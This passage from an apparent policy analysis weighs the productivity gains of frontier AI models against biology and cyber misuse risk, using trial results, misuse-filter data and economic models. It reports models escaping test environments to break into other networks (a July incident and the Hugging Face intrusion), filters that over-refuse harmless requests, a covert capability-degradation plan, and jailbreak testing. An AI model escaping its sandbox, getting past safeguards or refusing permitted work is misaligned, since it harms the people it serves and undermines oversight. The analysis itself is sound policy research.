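- Across the four tasks after the first, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
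- A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show what a newer model would add. The work was also easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

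### What has changed since the trial

The obvious explanation for these results is that reading instructions can't replace practice, but the models' mistakes also seem to have held the AI group back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, including about which materials to use, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Nobody has published a similar trial with the newer models, so it is unclear how many more beginners would now succeed.

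Biosecurity researchers also disagree about how much the need for practice protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells. But fewer than one in 15 of those beginners finished the core tasks, so the difficulties do seem to accumulate. Automated laboratories could remove some of them. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes one in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still had to build, stock and repair it, and the work didn't show that a beginner could use it for anything dangerous.

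On tasks that need only a computer, AI already helps beginners a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. On one long written test about viruses, people with AI did no better than those without. AI agents can also do some of this work alone. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every agent tested beat the median human expert on three computer-based tasks. A developer who looked only at such scores would expect far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

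*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology could benefit more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Merali's translators also produced better work with better models, perhaps because they could recognise a better draft. If the same is true in biology, trials with beginners understate the risk from trained users, who are a smaller but more dangerous group.

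Only one of these biology studies used a widely available model as its baseline. Before releasing Beam, the developer Reflection tested whether the model helped beginners plan a biological attack more than the open-weight Kimi K3 did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts would look for 14 elements in a workable plan. The company concluded that neither model gives a beginner material help. Comparing a new model with a widely available one is the right way to measure marginal risk, but the trial was small, one unusual participant distorted the results and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison can also show only which model helps more. To show that neither helps, Reflection would need a group without AI or consistently poor plans from both groups.

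### Thresholds and late warnings

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before better trials are available. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A rule that covered only Anthropic's most expensive models would therefore leave out Opus 5.5, which by the company's own assessment may already help with known weapons.

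In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. This doubt is reasonable because a test that models already pass more often than experts do can't measure much further improvement, and one run on a small budget can miss an ability that a determined user would find.

Laboratory trials avoid these problems but take too long. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had replaced the models in the trial. The nonprofit SaferAI put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a trial of the newest model takes eight months from start to publication,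 an open-weight model of similar strength could be released before the results come out. To give a warning in time, developers would have to start the trial before release and share early results with regulators.

### Attacks that have already happened

Real cases could show what test scores leave out, and there are now several in hacking. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted attacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a defence consultancy that sells protection against such attacks, lists some of these cases. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In August 2026, suspected Chinese government hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several public bodies in an Asian country.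 Booz Allen also includes a July incident in which a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's network. That was an accident, so limiting public access would not have prevented it.

The espionage campaign happened before Mythos existed, so attackers did not need a Mythos-class model for this kind of operation. In AISI's later simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. If those simulations are a fair guide, a group that wanted to repeat the campaign after June 2026 could have used a free model, and Anthropic could not have detected it.

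October 2026 brought so many reports of critical flaws that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes these reports seriously as a sign that AI's risks to security have started to materialise. He also thinks the strain on the people who respond to such reports suggests that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the internet. A flaw can be reported without being used in an attack, and the rise in reports could mean that defenders are searching harder.

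At the end of that month, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, and their methods included fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argues that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, keeping the newest models from the public would have made little difference. Lambert also hesitates to draw conclusions from the theft, because cryptocurrency companies have been losing money to hackers for years. The theft is better evidence that companies take on a new risk when they connect AI tools to valuable systems than that AI has made huge thefts easier.

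### Why investigators can rarely name the model

After an attack, the victim has damaged files, network traffic records and perhaps some of the attacker's code. This evidence may suggest that AI was involved, for example if the attacker attacked many targets faster than a person could, but it seldom shows which model was used. Different models can write very similar code, and an attacker can edit it, combine code from several models or have one model rewrite another's code.

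The best evidence of misuse is the developer's record of requests, which exists only for models that run on the developer's computers or those of a cooperating host. Known cases therefore underrepresent misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Suppose criminals carry out 50 attacks with closed models and 50 with open-weight models they run themselves, and developers detect half of the attacks that appear in their records. The public would learn of 25 cases, all involving closed models, and might wrongly conclude that open-weight models play no part.

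Even a complete record wouldn't show how much the model added. A developer might prove that a thief used its newest model for every step, but the thief may have picked it for convenience, as many honest users do, when a cheaper one would have been enough. To measure the difference, researchers would have to repeat the attack in a safe copy of the victim's network, giving models of different strengths the same budget. The Firefox experiment did part of this, showing that one free model was good enough for one kind of attack. A similar study of a real theft would need the victim's cooperation, and few companies want outsiders to recreate an attack on them.

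## Whether misuse filters spare ordinary use

A perfect misuse filter would largely remove the trade-off between the benefits of ordinary use and the risk of misuse. An accountant could use Claude Fable 5.2 for her reconciliations, while a criminal with the same subscription would get no help with an exploit.

Misuse filters block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published figures on the model's filters, outside testers measured their effects, and the company has since loosened the filters twice.

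### How a filter and a fallback work

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a filter. Staff write detailed rules on which topics to allow and which to block. They turn the rules into training examples, train a small AI model (the classifier) on them, and test whether it sorts new requests correctly.

Deciding which requests to block is hard because many are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. These requests are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon. Anthropic blocks them, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

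Anthropic defines a false positive more narrowly, as a flag on a topic it didn't mean to block. By that definition, a flag on the vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus is correct, because virology is a blocked topic. The company's false positive figures therefore leave out many honest people whose questions the filter is meant to block.

Users of Claude's apps see a notice when a fallback passes their request to an Opus model. Software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal when the filter flags a request, unless its developer has set up a fallback. Opus has its own filters, and a fallback gives an attacker only as much help as Opus would have given anyway, so Fable's filter only has to withhold the additional help Fable could give.

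According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. The accountant could trigger a fallback by uploading the invoices of a client that supplies chemicals to laboratories. The conversation then stays on Opus until she switches it back, so one mistaken flag can affect several answers.

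### What Anthropic's percentages count

Anthropic's launch figure, that more than 95 per cent of sessions had no fallback, doesn't show how many of the other sessions were harmless, though some clearly were. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a session in which the user had typed only "hello!", and another about a security specialist who wanted help editing a résumé. An immunologist complained that the word "cancer" set off the filter. Osmani, a software developer, was switched from Fable to a fallback model while asking for a statistics calculator for clinical trials. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade the day after the launch, though the model soon answered it normally.

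These cases show that the filters made obvious mistakes, but not how often. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, also called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic counted sessions, not requests. The difference is small for a short chat, but an agent on a long job may send hundreds of requests in one session. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, at random. A chat with five requests then has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false flag, while a job with 500 requests has a 39 per cent chance. Real flags cluster around certain topics, so a long payroll job may never trigger one. But Fable's lead over other models is largest on long jobs, where an interruption also disrupts the user most.

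A much smaller figure that circulated at the launch, 0.03 per cent, is Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic affected by separate limits on requests about developing advanced AI. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes it from the original system card (the developer's safety report on a model). The estimate leaves out the cybersecurity and biology filters, so it can't be compared with the 5 per cent of sessions.

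### Why rare misuse makes most flags false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false flags if very few people intend harm. Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 per cent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The table shows the results for ten million sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
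| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 flags are correct, about one in 1,050. The filter classifies 99 per cent of all sessions correctly, but there are so many harmless sessions that the 1 per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber the malicious ones. Even if the false-positive rate were ten times lower, only about one flag in 106 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000.

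If one session in 100,000 were malicious and Fable 5's filters triggered in 5 per cent of sessions, at most one flagged session in 5,000 would be malicious, even if the filters missed none. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented.

At these odds, a flag is very weak evidence that a user means harm. A developer that closed every flagged account in the example would cut off about 1,000 honest users for each malicious one. Switching flagged requests to a weaker model is a more proportionate response, as long as that model does the job nearly as well.

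Malicious requests are probably more common in a field such as virology. If one virology session in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 12 of the same filter's flags would be correct. But honest and malicious requests are also hardest to tell apart in such fields, so a real filter would wrongly flag far more than 1 per cent of the honest ones.

### Who bears the burden

Filters that interrupt few sessions overall can still interrupt most sessions for a small group of users. Suppose biologists and security specialists make up 4 per cent of users, and the filters interrupt 80 per cent of their sessions but fewer than 2 per cent of everyone else's. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the overall rate would be about 5 per cent, even though the specialists could seldom use the model without interruption.

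Independent tests of Fable 5 found a similar pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored the model in two ways, first including the answers that Opus 4.8 gave after a fallback and then counting every refusal as a failure. The model's score on the firm's overall index was 75.14 per cent with the fallback answers and 74.92 per cent when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, and it dropped from second place to 94th.

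The two GPQA scores also imply that the filters stopped between about 38 and 44 per cent of the questions. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the 37.6-point difference between the scores, so the filters must have stopped at least that share. Fable answered 55.56 per cent correctly by itself, so the filters can't have stopped more than the other 44 per cent.

The lower score applies to software with no fallback. A science student using Claude's app would have got the Opus answers, which kept the combined score among the best. On questions like these, students using the app lost little apart from some inconvenience. A student whose university had built its own study tool on Fable could have lost much more if nobody had set up the fallback.

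The filters affected longer work more. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks. It passed 22.8 per cent of those it completed by itself, compared with a pass rate of 17.6 per cent on those the filters handed to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. Including the fallbacks, Fable scored 22 per cent, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 24 per cent. A buyer who chose Fable for its unfiltered ability might have done better with GPT-5.5.

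Professional biologists lost the most, because the filters kept them from using the model in the field where it would have helped them most. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's own scientists preferred the molecular biology hypotheses of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, to those of Opus models about 80 per cent of the time. That gap is much larger than the one between the newest models and cheap ones in drafting office documents.

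Vetted access restores this ability for only some of them. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 in September, it was available only to organisations in the United States. A student, or a programmer building one calculator for a clinical trial, may not belong to any organisation that could apply.

Users can't avoid the filters by choosing a less expensive Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has biology filters similar to Fable's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. As cheaper models improve, their developers will probably have to add similar filters, so more people will encounter them.

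The safeguards can burden ordinary users without triggering a fallback. To disrupt attacks on its filters, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including some blocked by the biology filters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to expose its private questions to Fable because Anthropic kept business customers' traffic for 30 days. Since September, eligible companies have been able to use the model without this storage while Anthropic builds a system that stores the data on the customer's side. Anthropic designed that system for large organisations, so it may not help a small accountancy practice with the same concern.

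### What the August change fixed

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for its biology filter and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. People could now ask Fable to interpret a laboratory result or explain symptoms, students could use it to learn biology, and doctors got more help with clinical work.

The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design, and Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The change therefore helped patients and students far more than researchers. If the filter had been causing 100 biology fallbacks a day, 15 would remain, and professionals would probably account for a larger share of them than before.

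Anthropic's August announcement applied the 85 per cent to all biology-related fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description is of almost no use to a researcher. Neither description shows how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says only that its checks found the filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content.

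Still, an 85 per cent cut within two months of the launch suggests that much of the original burden was avoidable. The company could have waited for the better filter, but it estimated that this would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone. An accountant would probably prefer the early release with clumsy filters, while a biologist had little to lose from waiting because Fable was hardly usable for biology until the filter improved.

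### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic told users about fallbacks in cybersecurity and biology, but at first it planned to add a third kind of restriction without telling them. When someone asked for help developing advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic would do this by altering the request or adjusting the model's inner workings.

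These limits were estimated to affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, and Anthropic expected them to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1 per cent of all traffic, the limits would have affected nearly a third of their requests. AI laboratories probably produce far more traffic than an average customer, so the share of their requests affected may have been much lower.

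The plan provoked anger within hours of the launch. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes critics including open-model researchers and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters and consistent in doing so, but considered the hidden ones damaging.

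Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports the company's statement that the limits partly served national security, because they stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips. The limits also protect Anthropic from competitors, as do its filters against distillation.

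Anthropic's explanation for hiding the filter points to a real difficulty. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reports the company's argument that people can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned that visible limits would mean more false positives for a while.

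Visible limits are still better for ordinary users than hidden ones. Someone who sees a notice can try another model or complain, and complaints help the developer correct the filter. Without a notice, a user may waste days on a deliberately weakened answer or conclude that the method doesn't work. Hidden limits would also spoil comparisons between models, because testers couldn't tell a poor answer from a restricted one.

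### How well the filters stop attackers

Even if filters mostly spare ordinary users, they don't justify wide release if criminals can get past them. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's filters prevented any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade them. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters on nearly any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test.

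Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cybersecurity filters is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This is good evidence that the filters stop casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they would stop a patient and well-funded group. The company also thinks that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biology abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights, which a filter on customers' requests would not prevent. Filters that are good enough for one model also do not remain good enough for the next, which is why Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November.

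### Whether hacking can be separated from ordinary coding

Biology is fairly easy to separate from an accountant's work, but hacking is much harder to separate from programming. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it start by asking the same question about the same code.

With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began letting the public use the model to find security flaws, but not to write exploits for them or to test whether they could break into a system. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that drop came from allowing searches for flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the filters became.

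The new boundary fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits. It also hinders defenders, because a maintainer who can't test a suspected flaw with an exploit may get more false alarms.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because the filters interrupted them.

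Ordinary technical work still sometimes triggers the filters. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. They are the same model, so the filters probably explain most of the five-point gap, though some of it may be chance. The earlier filters could be far more disruptive. The Batch's chart shows a fallback rate of 100 per cent for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a programming test.

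Users can run an open-weight model without misuse filters, so a developer that publishes the weights has to limit the model itself. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

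The model therefore failed twice as many of the tasks, 19 per cent instead of 9.5. But its predecessor had passed only 33 per cent, so the removal took away about one-sixth of the improvement between the two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK institute's simulated attacks, which suggests that it kept most of the abilities an attacker needs.

A likely reason is that much of the skill comes from general coding and reasoning rather than from texts about hacking. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview's skill comes from these general abilities. In biology, Anthropic's Mythos-class models likewise predicted how a genetic change affects a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this task.

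Moonshot would have to compare the model's ordinary coding scores before and after the removal to show what else it lost. The finished model drafts office documents about as well as Claude Fable 5.2, so any damage to everyday work was probably not severe. It might still have lost some skill at debugging or writing secure code, which a drafting test would hardly reveal.

Meta's Muse Spark is good at office tasks and fails at complete cyberattacks, but that doesn't show whether Meta could have made it an excellent programmer while keeping it equally poor at hacking. Removing training data, unlike filtering, also prevents a developer from making exceptions for legitimate users. Moonshot can't offer a hospital's security team a skill its model never learned, whereas Anthropic can lift its filters for that team.

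## How to weigh the gain against the risk, and what would settle it

Anyone who wants to compare the accountant's lost hours with a smaller chance of a cyberattack has to express both in the same unit, and money is the easiest. A restriction is then worth having if:

expected harm prevented > benefits delayed + protection denied to defenders

A six-month delay prevents only the attacks that would have happened in those six months, plus any later ones that defenders use the time to rule out.

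The last term is easy to forget. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried using frontier models from commercial developers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the work, but a team without such a model would have been worse off.

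### Whom a restriction delays

A restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. A state or a rich criminal group might steal one, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release, while a small security team usually can't. Commey models this difference mathematically. In the main example, which uses illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, about 61 per cent of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders. Petty criminals have almost no other route, so the choice between restricting and releasing a model would affect them most.

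A head start for selected defenders works if they install their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If installation takes 4.8 months on average, as in the main example, a four-month head start works about half the time in the same model. Even an unlimited head start works only 72 per cent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute before the defenders finish.

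Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model on the developer's computers in 18.3 per cent, and publishing the weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. The share for keeping the model on the developer's computers rose to 32.3 per cent with a wider range and fell to 7.7 per cent with a narrower one. That policy also covers models on public sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the results are more useful for deciding whether to publish weights than for deciding who should be allowed to buy access.

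### One baseline for both margins

The rule works only if the gain and the risk have the same baseline. The table uses invented yearly figures for a new model.

| | Compared with no AI | Compared with the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| Added expected harm | $20 billion | $6 billion |

The new model does $30 billion more good than harm compared with no AI, but $2 billion more harm than good compared with the best open-weight model. Mixing the two comparisons gives much more extreme results and largely decides the answer in advance. Counting only the $4 billion benefit over the open-weight model but the full $20 billion of harm gives a net loss of $16 billion, while counting the full $50 billion benefit but only the $6 billion of added harm gives a net gain of $44 billion.

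The right baseline is what people could still use under the restriction. A rule that withholds only the newest model leaves older and open-weight models available, so the second column applies. Both figures in that column shrink as open-weight models get closer to the frontier. If a free model could do everything the newest one does, restricting the newest one would neither set users back nor protect anyone.

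Each baseline has its uses, but it is misleading to measure the gain against one and the risk against the other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without any language models, from historical rates, past incidents and expert review, and then works out how much the models add. This is a reasonable way to measure the risk from language models in general. But a regulator who compared that total with the one hour a month the accountant gains over last year's model would probably restrict almost any model. Uren uses a near baseline for risk when he argues that open-weight models have made the debate over Mythos moot. Comparing that small marginal risk with the whole value of AI at work would be equally misleading.

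A shared baseline can include different models for different people, because large open-weight models need expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, according to Commey, so a rich criminal group might run it while the accountant used another cheap model. Both margins should therefore be measured under the same restriction on the same date, against whatever each person would really use.

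Comparing each release only with the one before it also lets risk build up over a series of releases, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the total could grow exponentially. A regulator who instead measures risk from a fixed date must also count the benefits from that date, to avoid comparing the risk from, say, ten releases with the benefit from one.

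### If free models are further behind in hacking

Free models may be six to seven months behind in hacking but only three to five in general work, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Suppose the real gaps are six and four months. During the last two months of a six-month restriction, the accountant would already have a free substitute for the newest model, but an attacker would not. Most users would give up very little for those two months of protection, which is a good argument for withholding hacking abilities for longer than the rest of a model.

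The two estimates aren't directly comparable because they use different tests and count the months differently. *How far behind are open models?* found a general lag of eight to ten months on private tests. If that figure is a better guide to unfamiliar office work, free models are further behind in office work than in hacking, and the argument reverses.

Comparing the two lags for a single model removes part of the problem. When Moonshot published its weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on a general index and four to five months behind in simulated attacks. But the general index included only publicly available models, while the attack tests compared Kimi with Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted users. Both lags were also measured when developers of open-weight models could usually study the newest closed models and train on their answers. Restricting access to those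 models for a long time would make that harder and might lengthen both lags.

### The price of a six-month delay

Suppose a restriction always keeps the public six months behind the frontier. In Merali's trial, a year of model progress cut the time a task takes by about 8 per cent. At that rate, half a year of progress saves about 4.1 per cent (one minus the square root of 0.92). Suppose also, using invented figures, that ten million professionals each do five hours of AI-assisted work a week and that their time is worth $40 an hour. That work is worth $104 billion a year, so the restriction costs about $4.2 billion a year. Each person loses about 11 hours a year, worth $425.

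Suppose also that the restriction makes one $100 billion disaster less likely. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 4.2 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. If the chance was already below 4.2 per cent, the restriction could not pay for itself even if it removed the danger completely.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Yearly cost of the restriction | Fall in yearly chance needed to break even |
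|---|---|---|
| No change | $4.2 billion | 4.2 points |
| A year of progress saves 0.4% of task time | $0.2 billion | 0.2 points |
| A year of progress saves 15% of task time | $8.1 billion | 8.1 points |
| The public is 3 months behind | $2.1 billion | 2.1 points |
| The public is 12 months behind | $8.3 billion | 8.3 points |
| 100 million professionals lose access | $42 billion | 42 points |
| The restriction affects only 5% of the work | $0.2 billion | 0.2 points |
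| The disaster costs $10 billion | $4.2 billion | 42 points |
| The disaster costs $10 trillion | $4.2 billion | 0.04 points |

The savings of 0.4 and 15 per cent are roughly the lowest and highest that Merali's data allow. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce an effect as large as his about 4 per cent of the time, so the data only just rule out zero.

The size of the disaster matters most, because its plausible values differ by a factor of a thousand. The restriction would be justified if it stopped a $10 billion cyberattack about every two years and four months, or if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by about one in 2,400. A trial with office workers could not change the result nearly as much, unless it found that far more people were affected or that the newest models allow valuable new kinds of work.

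The scope of the restriction matters a great deal too. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a fallback. If a filter delays only 5 per cent of the work, it needs to prevent only a twentieth as much harm as withholding the whole model. (This assumes that the blocked work is worth no more than the rest, which is probably false for biologists.)

A temporary delay also costs much less than a permanent lag. If developers released nothing new for six months and the public then caught up at once, users' losses would grow from zero on the first day to 4.1 per cent of their time on the last. The total cost would be about $1.1 billion.

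The example also leaves out defenders. If public access to the newest model let them cut the yearly chance of the same disaster by one percentage point, the restriction would have to cut the risk from attackers by 5.2 points instead of 4.2.

### What the example leaves out

People would lose more than saved time. In an earlier example, also with invented figures, the accountant lost about $67 a month from waiting for new uses, while the time she loses here is worth $35 a month. If all ten million professionals lost as much from delayed new uses as she did, the yearly cost would rise by $8 billion, to about $12 billion.

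The example can account for deaths only if they are given a dollar value. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses American policymakers' figure of about $10 million per life. At that value, a $100 billion disaster is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and the restriction's yearly cost is equivalent to about 425. If keeping scientists six months behind slowed medical research enough to cause 1,000 deaths a year, that would add $10 billion a year to the restriction's cost, more than twice the value of all the lost office time.

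Some benefits of publishing a model's weights are hard to quantify, and a rule that delays publication delays them too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny, a wider spread of power, AI research and further innovation.

A dollar total also doesn't show who bears the losses. The restriction costs each professional about $425 a year, while an attack on a hospital could kill a few patients. Someone who thinks it is wrong to endanger strangers for convenience would restrict more than the rule suggests, and someone worried about countries that never get the newest models might restrict less.

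### What economists say about waiting

The example treats the chance of a disaster as known, but nobody knows it, and one reason to wait is that people may learn more about it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a new technology when this chance is unknown. They assume that the technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable it has become. In their model, people learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

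Under these assumptions, industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. In the paper's main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case disaster strikes after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

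The result that a more productive technology should spread more slowly holds only when the possible damage is larger than the benefit. One reason for it is that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it. In industries where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

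This supports slow adoption of the most dangerous uses much more than it supports a pause of a few months. With the paper's numbers, four months without a disaster would lower the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous only from 20 per cent to 19.7 per cent, while twenty years would lower it to 8.4 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that regulators can do better than leaving the decision to companies by letting low-damage industries adopt freely and making the others wait. A misuse filter that allows bookkeeping and blocks virology works in a similar way. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

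The conclusion can reverse if people learn about harms by using the technology, as in Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Suppose a model brings $1 billion of benefits a year but does $3 billion of damage a year if it turns out to be harmful. If no one can learn more about the harm, releasing the model is worthwhile only if the chance that it is harmful is below one in three. Now suppose a year of wide use would show whether the model is harmful, and the developer could then withdraw it. If the model is harmful, the loss lasts one year, and if it is safe, the benefits continue for a second year. Over the two years, release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below one in two.

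The result changes when a release can't be reversed. Gans finds that a regulator who starts out optimistic should then release a model more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, while a pessimistic one may still want a limited release as an experiment. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, the regulator doesn't need to release the model to learn about it.

These distinctions matter for AI models because Anthropic can switch off Fable 5.2, but Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hacking and biology also differ in these ways. Wide use can reveal a new kind of fraud while there is still time to respond. But finding out that way whether a model can help someone start a pandemic would be reckless, so a regulator has to rely on laboratory tests for that danger.

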